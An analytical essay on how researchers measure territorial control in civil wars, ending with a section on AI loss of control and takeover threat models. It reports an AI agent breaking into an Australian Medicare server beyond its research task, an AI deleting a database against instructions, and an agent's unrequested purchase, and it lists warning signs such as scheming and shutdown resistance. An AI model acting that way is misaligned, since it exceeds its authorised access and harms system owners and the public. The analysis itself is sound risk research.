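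| First month | Government in second month | Contested in second month | Rebel in second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Contested | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| Rebel | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.140 |

Rebel control in both months has the highest score. The best guess from the first month alone would have been that the cell was contested, so the quiet second month changes the estimate for the first. If the first month's events had been mostly terrorism and the second month just as quiet, the same calculation would have given government control in both months.

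The winning sequence has only 42% of the total score, so the true sequence is more likely than not a different one. Anders builds the maps from the winning sequence alone, so they don't show how close the other sequences' scores were.

With five zones and ten years of monthly data, there are too many sequences to score one by one. Anders uses the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best sequence leading to each zone in each month and extends those five sequences to the next month. It finds the same best sequence as scoring all of them would.

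### Testing the estimates in Colombia and Nigeria

The method suits wars in which the rebels are much weaker than the government, since stronger rebels need terrorism less. Anders lists 37 conflicts between 1997 and 2011 in which the rebels had at most half the government's strength, but publishes estimates for only two. *Latent Control*, a post by afogarty85 on a personal website, applies a similar model to Afghanistan.

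The Colombian estimates cover the war between the government and the FARC rebels from 2006 to 2017. Anders checked them against forest loss after the 2016 peace agreement. The FARC had restricted logging, partly because trees hid its fighters from aircraft. When it disarmed, criminal groups moved in and cleared more land. If the estimates are right, forest loss should have been most common where they show the biggest shift from rebel to government control.

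In 2016, a shift equal to one step on the five-zone scale was associated with a rise in the predicted chance of deforestation from 5.6% to 9.1%. But the result depends on relatively few places, because the model gave at least three-quarters of the yearly observations the highest possible score for government control. The estimates of control also come entirely from recorded violence, so the test may show only that people cleared forest where the violence had stopped, whoever had been in control.

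The estimates for Nigeria cover 942 cells in 15 states from 2008 to 2017. They show Boko Haram gaining ground from 2011, consolidating its hold on the northeast by 2014, and losing much of its territory in 2015 and 2016. This matches the general course of the war.

Anders also compared the Nigerian estimates with a second map based on ACLED's codes for changes of territory. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if both put the cells in the same order, ranged from 0.21 to 0.35 across years. The estimates showed more places under full rebel control and fewer contested ones than the ACLED map did.

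The low correlation is partly due to the data. Anders treated battles that ACLED codes as leaving control unchanged as a sign of parity, but ACLED also uses that code when the government fully holds a town and repels an attack. The ACLED map also assumes that the government controls any cell with no violence for six months. Anders thinks the map probably understates Boko Haram's control in 2014 and advises caution about the comparison. The Nigerian test therefore supports the broad trend much better than the estimate for any particular cell.

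### Mapping how far an armed side can travel

Tao, Strandow and colleagues (2016), in *A Hybrid Approach to Modeling Territorial Control in Violent Armed Conflicts*, start instead with places that an armed side is known to hold and estimate how far it could travel from them. They compare this to working out a service area, as a planner might for a fire station.

In *Mapping Territorial Control in Civil Wars*, Walsh, Findley and colleagues take each clash between a government and rebels from UCDP GED and identify who attacked and who held the place afterwards. They turn this into a five-point score, from complete government control to complete rebel control. Software then combines the scores with data on roads and terrain and with assumptions about how fast armed groups move.

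Much of sub-Saharan Africa has few roads, so Tao and colleagues add a network of artificial paths across open country, where travel is slower. If fighters drive at 40 kilometres an hour and walk at 4, in two hours they could travel 80 kilometres by road but only 8 on foot. The resulting areas of control stretch along the roads instead of forming circles like the ones Grieco drew around bases in Sierra Leone.

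The map of Liberia in 2003 shows the government in complete control of only a few small areas, while one of two rebel groups held the port of Buchanan. A series of maps of Angola shows control by the government and the UNITA rebels from 1989 to 2001, but 1997 is missing because the Uppsala programme didn't classify the conflict as a civil war that year.

The method assumes that a side controls the places it can reach quickly. Kalyvas's rules for the Argolid also counted garrisons within an hour of a village, but only alongside other signs of control. An army that can reach a village in an hour may still have no informers there, and the rebels may come every night after it leaves.

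The approach also requires someone to read the reports on each clash and decide who won. Anders calls this extremely labour-intensive and notes that the researchers had not released any data by 2019. Walsh and colleagues were working on software to do part of the coding.

### What a place with no recorded violence means

A month without recorded violence is hard to interpret. The government or the rebels may have full control, the two sides may share the place under a truce, or nobody may live there. If the two sides have equal control, villagers may be too afraid to inform on anyone, as Kalyvas predicts, although soldiers could still fight nearby. Attacks may also have gone unreported.

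Anders's model uses the months before and after a quiet month to distinguish full rebel control from full government control. The quiet month alone can't distinguish them, because the model sets its probability at 60% under either. If rebels had dominant control of the cell the month before, full rebel control is ten times as likely to follow as full government control, and if the government had dominant control, full government control is 25 times as likely to follow as full rebel control.

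After a long period without violence, the model gives government control a higher probability than rebel control. A cell under full government control has a 37.5% chance of remaining so for another month, compared with 25% for a cell under full rebel control. If both were equally likely at the start, a year without violence makes unbroken government control about 86 times as likely as unbroken rebel control. The model would therefore classify a secure rebel stronghold as government-controlled unless earlier fighting or other information indicated rebel control.

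Anders recognises this problem. The FARC held a lot of territory in the 1990s, but the exact locations of its strongholds were unknown, so the estimates probably understate its control in the early years. A researcher who knew where a stronghold was could set its cell to start under rebel control.

In the model, parity produces both battles and terrorism, so a cell at parity has only a 5% chance of a quiet month. If the two sides shared a valley peacefully, as in some of the bargains that Staniland describes, the model would also almost certainly misclassify it as under one side's full control.

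Walsh and colleagues use the label "uncontested sovereignty" for areas with no evidence of fighting between the government and rebels, rather than assigning them to a rebel group or calling them contested. These areas make up most of the territory on their maps. They acknowledge that they have little idea how much presence the government has there, and hoped to find out more by adding other events, such as protests. Their label is more cautious than Anders's estimates, but it leaves the degree of control unknown across most of the map.

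Neither method can recover attacks that are missing from the data. Anders leaves out Colombia's Amazon and Orinoco regions because so few people live there that many attacks may have gone unreported. But an armed group that fully controls an area can also keep reporters out, so coverage may be worst in the strongholds that researchers most want to find.

Datasets can differ widely even on a heavily reported war. For the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Zhukov counted 40,448 conflict events in ACLED, compared with 27,858 in ICEWS and 778,350 in GDELT, two datasets that use automated coding. Events in ACLED became more frequent from the middle of 2022, while those in the other two peaked at the start of the invasion and then levelled off. Some of the difference comes from duplicate reports and different definitions, but whatever its cause, it would affect a method that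 infers control from the amount of violence.

Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring where fighting happens instead of who is in control. *A new geography of civil war* (Kikuta 2020) uses machine learning to draw the boundaries of conflict zones, so that a whole province isn't counted as a war zone because of one attack. Its dataset covers all countries from 1989 to 2019. *Introducing the Spatial Conflict Dynamics indicator of political violence* (Walther, Radil and colleagues 2020) measures how intense violence is in each region of North and West Africa and how tightly it clusters. These measures aren't meant to show who is in control, so they can't be used to distinguish a peaceful government town from a rebel stronghold.

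### When violence stands in for control

Some studies simply treat a group's violence as a sign that it controls a place. *Peace Dividends* (Fajardo-Steinhäuser, 2024) does this for Colombia, comparing municipalities under the FARC with ones under a smaller rebel group, the ELN, before and after the FARC's ceasefire of December 2014. Both groups often ruled through intimidation and informal influence, so it is hard to find out which one ran a municipality. Fajardo-Steinhäuser therefore uses official counts of each group's violent acts, citing earlier research that they are a good guide to its presence.

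This is a reasonable way to study the ceasefire's effects, since it identifies both groups' municipalities in the same way. Clashes between armed groups fell by about half in the FARC's municipalities compared with the ELN's, while economic activity didn't improve. But a researcher couldn't use the same data to test whether control causes violence. A municipality where the FARC's rule was so secure that it hardly needed violence would not count as a FARC municipality. The researcher would then find that the FARC was violent wherever it had control, because the researcher had used violence to identify control.

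*Network Dynamics in the Colombian Armed Conflict* (Perdomo-Londoño, Sosa and Camargo-Díaz, 2025) maps the influence of the FARC and its paramilitary enemies between 1980 and 2007 from killings, disappearances, kidnappings and other abuses of civilians, leaving out battles. It finds that the groups' areas overlapped in complicated ways when the conflict was widespread, and presents this as a link between rising abuse of civilians and divided control. Some of that link comes from the method itself, since more recorded abuse creates more connections between groups and municipalities. The map also leaves out most victims, because the researchers could link only 85,166 of the 318,826 documented in the database to a particular armed structure.

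A less obvious version of the problem can arise when the measures of control and violence come from the same dataset. Welsh's *Your space or mine?* uses ACLED to measure both where armed groups in sub-Saharan Africa had taken territory and where they attacked civilians. It finds that attacks were most likely where a group controlled territory and also faced rival groups. Capturing a town and attacking civilians are different kinds of event, so the test isn't circular in the way the Colombian one would be. But places with more journalists will tend to have more recorded captures and more recorded attacks, which could make the two seem more closely related than they are.

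Anders's estimates carry the same risk. The model assumes that terrorism is most common where the government is dominant, so using its estimates to test that claim would partly test the model's own assumption. The estimates are safer for studying things that didn't go into them, such as how armed groups provide public services, a topic Anders suggests.

### Daily maps, satellites and language models

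Much of the newer work on control concerns Ukraine, where two armies face each other across a front line. Zhukov launched the VIINA project in March 2022, and it was still being updated daily in 2026. It classifies each of about 33,000 Ukrainian towns and villages as under Ukrainian control, under Russian control or contested.

The current version of VIINA draws on the Ukrainian site DeepStateMap, maps from the US-based Institute for the Study of War, crowdsourced maps on Wikipedia and its own analysis of news reports. When these sources disagree, VIINA follows the majority and uses DeepStateMap to break ties. In February 2023, a Russian news agency reported that the city of Bakhmut was "practically" under Russian control, but the other sources didn't support this, so VIINA kept the city classified as contested.

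A language model called BERT picks out the news headlines that report a change of control. VIINA gives BERT's accuracy as 94%. But the published scores imply that only 54 of the 725 test headlines were about control, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 93% of the time. The scores also imply that BERT found 41 of the 54 and wrongly flagged 29 others. Comparing several sources helps keep such mistakes off the map.

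These figures measure how well the software reads headlines. Nobody has a definitive record of who held each place on each day, so Zhukov can't say how accurate the map is. The sources may also share errors, since volunteers who draw one map can consult another. Even ACLED doesn't produce its own map of control for Ukraine, and its *Ukraine conflict monitor* uses weekly maps from an outside organisation, Black Bird Group.

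Satellite images offer evidence that doesn't depend on journalists. Zhukov compared VIINA's control data with the nighttime brightness of 880 Ukrainian towns over eleven months. After a month in which neither side fully controlled a town, its lights were about 43% dimmer than otherwise expected. Russian-occupied towns were about 29% brighter than those under Ukrainian control.

Night lights could therefore help to identify contested towns, but they are a poor guide to which side is in control. Russian missiles had damaged Ukraine's power grid, which may explain much of the gap in brightness between occupied and Ukrainian-held towns. In another war, the government's towns might be brighter. *Nighttime lights as a proxy for conflict intensity and infrastructure recovery* proposes using night lights alongside other data in Yemen and Ukraine, particularly where reporting is limited. In a rural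 area with no recorded attacks, steady lights would suggest that people still live there, but would not show which side they obey.

Language models could make it much cheaper to code events in wars that few researchers follow. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested four general-purpose models on conflict events in Nigeria and Cameroon, along with two models trained further on 81,104 African events from ACLED. It found that models often gave untrustworthy explanations when they changed their answers, even when their confidence seemed better matched to their accuracy. The general-purpose models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so stronger models might do better. But even a model that made no errors could not code events that went unreported because no reporter could reach the village.

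## Field studies of armed groups that rule where they are not present

NATO's district ratings, Anders's estimates and Kalyvas's zones give each place a single position on a scale from government to rebel control. In *Rethinking armed group control*, Bahiss, Jackson and colleagues (2022) object that armed groups mainly want to control what people do, and often manage to in places far from any ground their fighters hold. They argue that before August 2021 the Taliban already ran many of the Afghan districts that maps showed as the government's.

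Their Afghan evidence comes from 45 interviews with Taliban commanders, Taliban fighters and civilians in four northern provinces that the insurgency reached fairly late. For Mali and Somalia, they relied on published work, experts and key informants. The Afghan interviews took place in January 2022, five months after the Taliban took power, so commanders had reason to present their victory as well planned and civilians had reason to be careful about what they said. The researchers tried to confirm each claim independently and noted whether people had seen an event or only heard about it.

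### Six practices that need different amounts of presence

Bahiss and colleagues divide control into six practices. An armed group can begin most of them with few fighters present and extend them as its position becomes more secure.

| Practice | With little or occasional presence | With a secure presence |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Threats, backed by a few assassinations | Punishment through courts |
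| Settling disputes | A judge who arrives by motorbike | A permanent court |
| Taxation | Farmers bring the harvest tax to the group | Customs posts on main roads |
| Limits on movement | Temporary checkpoints | Blockades of whole towns |
| Access to aid and services | Attacks on state schools | Inspections of schools and clinics |
| Social rules | Preaching in the mosque | Public humiliation of offenders |

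Some Taliban taxes required less presence than others. Ushr, a traditional Islamic harvest tax that the Afghan state didn't collect, required only occasional visits. While the Taliban could move only at night, they asked farmers to bring the tax to them. They set up customs posts on the national ring road several years later, because those required fighters who could hold their positions.

In Somalia, people in government areas travel 30 or 40 kilometres to "court towns" run by the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The group also threatens officials and businessmen in Mogadishu, the government's capital, by phone. It can sometimes consult the state's financial records to work out how much a company should pay.

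In most of these cases, the group has some armed presence, though not a permanent one. A Mogadishu businessman pays al-Shabaab because it has people in the city who could kill him. Groups also limit some practices to areas they securely control. Al-Shabaab, for example, enforces its ban on khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, mostly in areas it broadly controls.

Bahiss and colleagues also report that some of Somalia's worst violence occurs where al-Shabaab has partial control. This would fit Kalyvas's theory if the places were in zone 2 or 4, but not if they were in zone 3, and "partial control" is too broad a category to tell which.

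### Taliban rule in districts the government held

Jackson (2018) interviewed 162 people about 20 Afghan districts for *Life under the Taliban shadow government*, starting in July 2017, during the war. About a third were current or former Taliban or their intermediaries, a third were government employees or aid workers, and a third were civilians. Jackson included new information only if three apparently independent sources confirmed it.

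In districts that NATO classed as contested or government-controlled, the government often held little beyond the district centre. Police or soldiers commonly staffed a checkpoint until about 4 p.m., when they withdrew and the Taliban took it over until morning. Jackson thinks the two sides had tacit deals in many districts, much like the bargains Staniland describes.

Courts were the first service the Taliban offered, and judges were working by about 2006. Someone with a land dispute could take a letter to the Taliban's own district governor, and a judge might arrive within hours and settle the matter that day. People who lost valued the speed less, and cases often went to trial again when control of an area changed.

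The state and aid agencies kept paying for schools and clinics, but the Taliban supervised them. Taliban officials vetted teachers, sat in on lessons and had absent staff's pay docked. One district education official told Jackson that "if the Taliban says something, of course I have to listen." In February 2018, the Taliban and the education ministry's office in Helmand province signed a memorandum that set penalties for absent teachers.

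The Taliban also had influence in cities. In Kunduz City, which the government held, a private university hung a curtain between male and female students after the Taliban objected to mixed classes. Businesses there and in parts of Kabul paid the Taliban a tenth or more of their income. In at least seven provinces, the Taliban collected most of the state electricity company's bills and issued receipts that looked like the company's own.

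Taliban rule still varied from district to district. Jackson couldn't find any girls' secondary school open in an area of heavy Taliban influence. But Smith (2020), in *Service Delivery in Taliban-Influenced Areas of Afghanistan*, describes how the Taliban closed such schools in Obeh district and village elders got them reopened by agreeing that only women would teach there.

Smith, who drew together studies of five districts, also found that the Taliban didn't try to open new schools and built almost no infrastructure. Much of their apparent government therefore depended on money from the state they were fighting. Without that money, they could still have judged disputes and collected taxes, but would have had far fewer teachers to supervise.

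Jackson concludes that the Taliban governed places before they captured them. In a later article, *Everyday negotiations with the Taliban insurgency* (2023), Jackson calls this "creeping coercion". The Taliban gained influence in a village through violence and courts, then imposed more and more rules. Modern War Institute's *The tyranny of color-coded maps*, which draws on research by Bahiss and colleagues, links this kind of rule to the mediated handovers and tacit deals through which many districts fell.

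The connection is plausible, but these studies can't show that Taliban courts or taxes caused the handovers. That would require comparing districts that had Taliban courts or taxes with similar districts that didn't. Jackson also chose mainly areas where Taliban influence was long-standing, so the interviews are better evidence of how this rule worked than of how much of Afghanistan lived under it.

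### Access to land and access to people

In *Social Control in Civil Wars*, Corinna Jentzsch and Abbey Steele separate territorial control from social control, the extent to which an armed group has access to people and their resources. They separate the two because rebels who tax a village lose the money if the villagers leave. They argue that a side needs both kinds of control to be sovereign, but it can pursue either one first or settle for one alone.

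A group with only territorial control has a corridor, such as a smuggling route through uninhabited land, while one with only social control has a network of people who pay or obey it in places it doesn't hold. When many people fled the Urabá region of Colombia in the early 1990s, some settled on the edge of Medellín, and the FARC kept in touch with them. A former FARC commander explained that controlling the population gave the group a chance of controlling the territory. A map of who held Urabá would not have shown these people once they left.

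Because people can move, armed groups use tactics that would make no sense for land:

- **Keeping people in.** Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers issued short-term travel permits, and people knew that the Tigers might kidnap or recruit their relatives if they didn't return. In part of Côte d'Ivoire, rebels supported schools so that families would stay.
- **Bringing people closer.** Mozambique's Renamo rebels made people live in rings around their bases. From 1996, Uganda's government forced villagers into camps to cut off a rebel group's food, information and recruits.
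- **Replacing people.** Colombian paramilitaries drove out villagers they suspected of helping the guerrillas, and years later they settled other people on the empty farms.

These cases show that control of land and control of people don't always go together, and that moving civilians can be a goal of the fighting as well as a side effect. They don't test which kind of control groups choose first, or why. Jentzsch and Steele acknowledge that groups often pursue both at once. They don't define levels of access to people that an observer could record, as Kalyvas did for control of villages.

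### Presence without rule in Colombia

An armed group can also be present in a place without ruling it. For *Wartime Institutions*, Arjona (2014) collected data on random samples of Colombian communities where guerrillas or paramilitaries had been present for at least six months since 1970. Residents built timelines of local events in groups, then gave individual interviews about who had made and enforced the rules. The study produced 1,328 observations of 90 community and armed group pairs.

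Arjona's team asked residents who had run their community and allowed more than one answer. Residents named an armed group in about 55% of the observations, state authorities in 32% and civilian leaders in 18%. In nearly half of the observations, armed groups were around but residents didn't name them as rulers.

The groups were also more involved in some areas of governance than in others. In about half of the observations, residents took disputes over land boundaries to an armed group, while in about 40% they went to the mayor or the police. The groups regulated movement and speech in about half of the communities where they were present, but clothing and sexual behaviour in only about a fifth.

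Arjona sorts these arrangements into three types. In "disorder", the armed group accepts no limits on its conduct, so civilians can't predict what it will do. In "aliocracy", it follows known rules but deals only with security and taxes. In "rebelocracy", it also regulates other parts of life, such as politics or private behaviour. Renamo practised aliocracy in most of the territory it occupied, leaving traditional chiefs in charge as long as they supplied food and kept people obedient. In Eritrea, the main rebel movement provided health care, settled disputes and carried out land reform.

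The Colombian data depend on memories up to forty years old. They also leave out communities where no armed group had a lasting presence, so they can't show how many places a group governed entirely from outside. But in about 35% of the guerrilla observations, fighters came only once a month or a few times a year. Comparing how often guerrillas ruled in those communities and in ones they visited daily would test Bahiss and colleagues' claim more directly than interviews in Taliban strongholds can.

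More than one armed group was present in about a fifth of the years that Arjona's data cover. The groups were fighting each other in only about a third of those cases, and in the rest they coexisted under some kind of deal. Counting the groups in a village therefore reveals little about how they divided power there. In *Rethinking “Control” in civil wars*, a short comment on the work by Bahiss and colleagues, Staniland raises the wider problem of what control is and how to think about the ways it varies. Staniland singles out as most interesting the finding that armed groups shape civilian life deep inside supposedly government-controlled areas.

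### One district scored two ways

In a hypothetical district, government soldiers guard the main road and the school by day but stay in their post at night, when rebels come to collect a tenth of the harvest as tax and settle disputes. Under the rules Kalyvas used in the Argolid, this district is in zone 3, because the garrison can't move freely at night and rebel fighters visit regularly. A rater who gave more weight to taxes might choose zone 4.

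A researcher could instead score each function separately, with 1 for full government control and 5 for full rebel control.

| Function | Who performs it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the road | Mostly the government | 2 |
| Running the school | The government | 1 |
| Taxing the harvest | The rebels | 5 |
| Judging disputes | Mostly the rebels | 4 |

The average is 3, which matches the zone. But a second district, where both sides patrol the road, interfere in the school, tax farmers and hold courts, would also average 3, with a 3 on every line. A farmer in the first district pays one harvest tax and knows which judge to see, while a farmer in the second pays both sides and may win a case before one judge and lose it before the other.

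Bahiss and colleagues point out that courts help armed groups learn about individuals and local quarrels. The rebels in the first district could therefore gather names in a place where Kalyvas expects neighbours to be too afraid to denounce each other.

Real districts are harder to score. In *One Land, Two Rules (6)*, Sabawoon describes Nad Ali, a district in Helmand roughly divided between the government and the Taliban. In the Taliban's part, only the government and aid agencies paid for public services, while the Taliban controlled school staffing and lessons and taxed development projects. "Running the school" would need at least two lines there, one for who paid the teachers and one for who chose them. The Taliban had also banned mobile phone companies, but a state company got around the ban by operating from the government's district compound.

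A Taliban-held village might count as zone 5 if government troops and officials could not enter it, even though the state would still be paying the teachers. Governments, like rebels, can keep some functions going in places where they have no soldiers.

### Whether a list can replace the scale

Defenders of the five zones can reply that Kalyvas's tests already include who collects taxes and drafts young men. NATO's criteria for Afghan districts included taxation too. If raters applied these tests properly, a district whose farmers all paid the Taliban would not count as fully under government control. Much of the objection therefore applies to maps that merge several levels into one colour, or to ratings that rely too heavily on the district centre. But Kalyvas's coding rules for the Argolid relied mainly on garrisons, movement and secret organisations, so ratings may leave out government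 functions even when the scale is meant to include them.

Territory still matters for many of those functions. Political Violence at a Glance, a research blog, cites a 2016 study by Stewart that found rebels need territorial control to provide social services to everyone. Bahiss and colleagues accept that presence remains important, and their account of customs posts supports this.

A single scale also makes it easier to compare hundreds of places, while with a list researchers must decide how to combine the items. Suppose a researcher adds dress rules, telephone hours and permits for aid workers to the invented district's list, and the rebels fully control all three. The average rises from 3 to about 3.9, although nothing in the district has changed. The designers of the Vietnam ratings faced the same problem when they combined their questions into one grade.

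Bahiss and colleagues concede that tracking every practice may take too many resources and that the most useful signs change during a war. In 2006, an analyst of the Taliban might have learned most from new kinds of attack, but by 2021 other signs mattered more. Changes in social behaviour are especially hard to measure.

A researcher could still ask the same few questions in every district, such as who collects the harvest tax, where people take land disputes and who moves about at night, and compare districts one question at a time without adding up the answers. There is good reason to record the answers separately, because in the fieldwork from Afghanistan, Somalia and Colombia, the side that performed one function often didn't perform the others.

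There is much less evidence that such a list would have given better warning of the Afghan collapse. Bahiss and colleagues designed their framework after the collapse and have not yet tested it on a war in progress. The Long War Journal's district map had faults, but it had already shown the government losing ground. The list would improve on that map only if records of courts and taxes from before an offensive could be used to predict which government districts would fall first.

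## Dates and degrees in writing on loss of control to AI

An observer of an Afghan district could ask who collected the harvest tax and who judged land disputes. Similar questions apply to AI, such as who can shut down the software that runs a port. Writers on loss of control to AI have more often asked when it will happen, or how much harm will follow if it does.

Writers on AI risk disagree about what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compare two widely used definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An AI system cheating on a test could already count as loss of control under the first definition,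 but the second covers only cases that are very hard or impossible to reverse.

### The point of no return

An AI takeover, in the most obvious sense, is complete when AI systems hold firm political control of the world and a monopoly on violence. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argues that people who want to reduce the risk should plan around an earlier date, the point of no return, when they lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That date could come years before any AI system visibly rules.

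The argument grew out of conversations about careers. Suppose someone expects a takeover in fifteen years and chooses a career in which they will start to have an impact in ten. If the point of no return is eight years away, they will be two years too late, even though the takeover will still be five years off.

Kokotajlo gives three examples of how this could happen. In the first, a lab has built a superhuman AI system and still has it confined, but nobody knows how to align it with human aims. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. In the second, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks efforts to slow them down. In the third, AI can do little except persuade, but it has made politics so tribal that neither AI projects nor governments will take warnings seriously.

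Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about catastrophes in general. The effects of climate change, for example, can arrive long after the last chance to prevent them, so Ord advises focusing on the time when people can still act.

In the persuasion example, a government could still order every data centre to close, but it wouldn't want to, and the people trying to warn it would have lost their influence. The point of no return therefore marks the end of one group's influence, and other people may still have plenty of control. The Afghan war had several such points. By July 2021, the commander of a surrounded garrison could do little to change the outcome, but the American president could still have ordered more air strikes.

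### The ball and the net

A critic argued in the comments on the post that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions, and so isn't a fact about the world. The critic's example was a falling ball and a net that can stop it only below a certain speed. A ball dropped from rest speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second. A net that can stop it at up to 19.6 metres per second has to catch it within two seconds of the drop, and a net that works at up to twice that speed has to catch it within four. Someone deciding how strong a net to buy couldn't use the point of no return to choose, because it depends on which net they buy.

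The critic also doubted that influence over AI would end at any identifiable moment. The critic argued that someone pessimistic about AI should think most of the chances to influence it have already gone, some when OpenAI was founded and others when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem in 1960. Kokotajlo had acknowledged at the end of the post that influence might fade over several years and might already be fading. The critic thought that influence is really lost continuously and that a single date could only approximate this loss.

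Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with the substance, and that the post had already tied the point of no return to a particular "we". He meant to define it relative to the influence this group has now, so even if the group had far more influence five years ago, the point of no return comes when it loses most of what little it has left.

This deals with the objection about the past, but the date still depends on what counts as "mostly" and on when someone asks. Suppose a group could lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it acted now, 8 if it waited a year, 5 after two years, 2 after three and 1 after four. The point of no return is two years away if the threshold is losing half of this influence, and four years away if it is losing nine-tenths. If the group uses the one-half threshold and asks again after two years, it will have 5 points left and the date will have moved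 to year three.

Another commenter suggested that influence could also grow, since people will know more about AI in the future and may be able to do more about it. If so, a group could pass its point of no return under either rule and later recover, which the phrase is supposed to rule out.

The critic did accept that the takeover itself would be a physical event that future historians could date exactly. Civil wars give reason to doubt even this, because their ends can be hard to date. The Taliban, for example, were still fighting in Panjshir after they had taken Kabul. An AI takeover could be just as hard to date if AI systems took over different places and functions at different times.

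A point of no return is still useful as a deadline for a particular group with a particular plan, but much less useful as a description of who is in control, because it can't show which powers people have lost or who now has them.

### The breach of a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself, had been given the harmless job of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

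Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the website's server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept any ongoing access.

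The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI explains in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. Staff there noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

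Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The Associated Press describes it as the first breach of its kind (*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, ABC News, 2026). Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026), but Hollingworth reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

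The breach does not seem to have brought Australia closer to a point of no return. In November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and penalties for companies that don't report such incidents quickly. If parliament passes the laws and the regulator can enforce them, the government will have more influence over AI companies than it had before the breach.

### Harm measured in dollars

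Stix and colleagues wanted to give officials a way to distinguish a minor malfunction from a disaster. They propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded Loss of Control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict Loss of Control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as with human extinction.

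Severity and persistence determine the degree of loss of control. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the damage it has already set off.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to see where real discussions of the subject fall. They found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a bad outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose economic damage they could estimate, six from existing estimates for similar disasters and six from their own rough calculations. Four of these end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

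They then turned each estimate into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The line between Deviation and Bounded Loss of Control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of the scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none fell below the line.

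The Medicare breach is almost certainly a Deviation. At a hypothetical cost of $10 million to investigate and repair, it would score about 47. Stix and colleagues put two earlier cases in this category. In one, an AI system deleted a company's entire database after being told not to change anything. In the other, an OpenAI agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They don't count a Deviation as loss of control, though they accept that some may be early warnings of it.

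They base this partly on the absence of any scenario below $1.4 billion, which is weak evidence because people who write about future AI disasters have little reason to describe small ones. The threshold is also higher than it needed to be. The same US assessment used $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to power stations would exceed that lower threshold but still count as a Deviation.

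A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 cases. But this puts every scenario on the diagonal of the graph, so the persistence score adds nothing to the severity score. Suppose an AI system copied itself onto thousands of computers and nobody could remove it, but it caused only $5 million in damage. It would score 45 for persistence, well inside the category for events that are easy to contain.

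Stix and colleagues warn that none of their boundaries are exact, and they invite others to find better measures than money. They also leave out human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. This omission matters to the question of who is in control, because people could gradually lose influence over an economy or a state without any single disaster that a researcher could price.

They do recognise that control can disappear before any harm occurs. They call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to tell when people lose control, especially in advance. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the report, describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has enough capability, resources and access for a single malfunction to cause a disaster. Like Kokotajlo's point of no return, this state can arrive with nothing visibly wrong.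 But Apollo Research thinks people could still hold off the disaster with monitoring, limits on what the system can do, and emergency plans, so they would still have some influence.

### Five levels of warning

Intelligence agencies watch for attacks by working out which signs would precede one and then looking for evidence of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method to AI. It lists seven signs:

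- scheming
- manipulation of people
- deception
- resistance to shutdown or replacement
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of a goal nobody intended
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour after release

The institute then grades the evidence on five warning levels, with a Level 0 for normal operation.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
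| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrections don't work; harm on a large scale |

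The Medicare breach fits the sign about resources, which includes access beyond authorised limits. Its level is less clear. The agent was in training or evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but Level 2 seems a better fit because a test is hardly controlled when the agent reaches a foreign government's server. If the agent also broke into the other three systems that Hollingworth mentions, there would be a case for Level 3.

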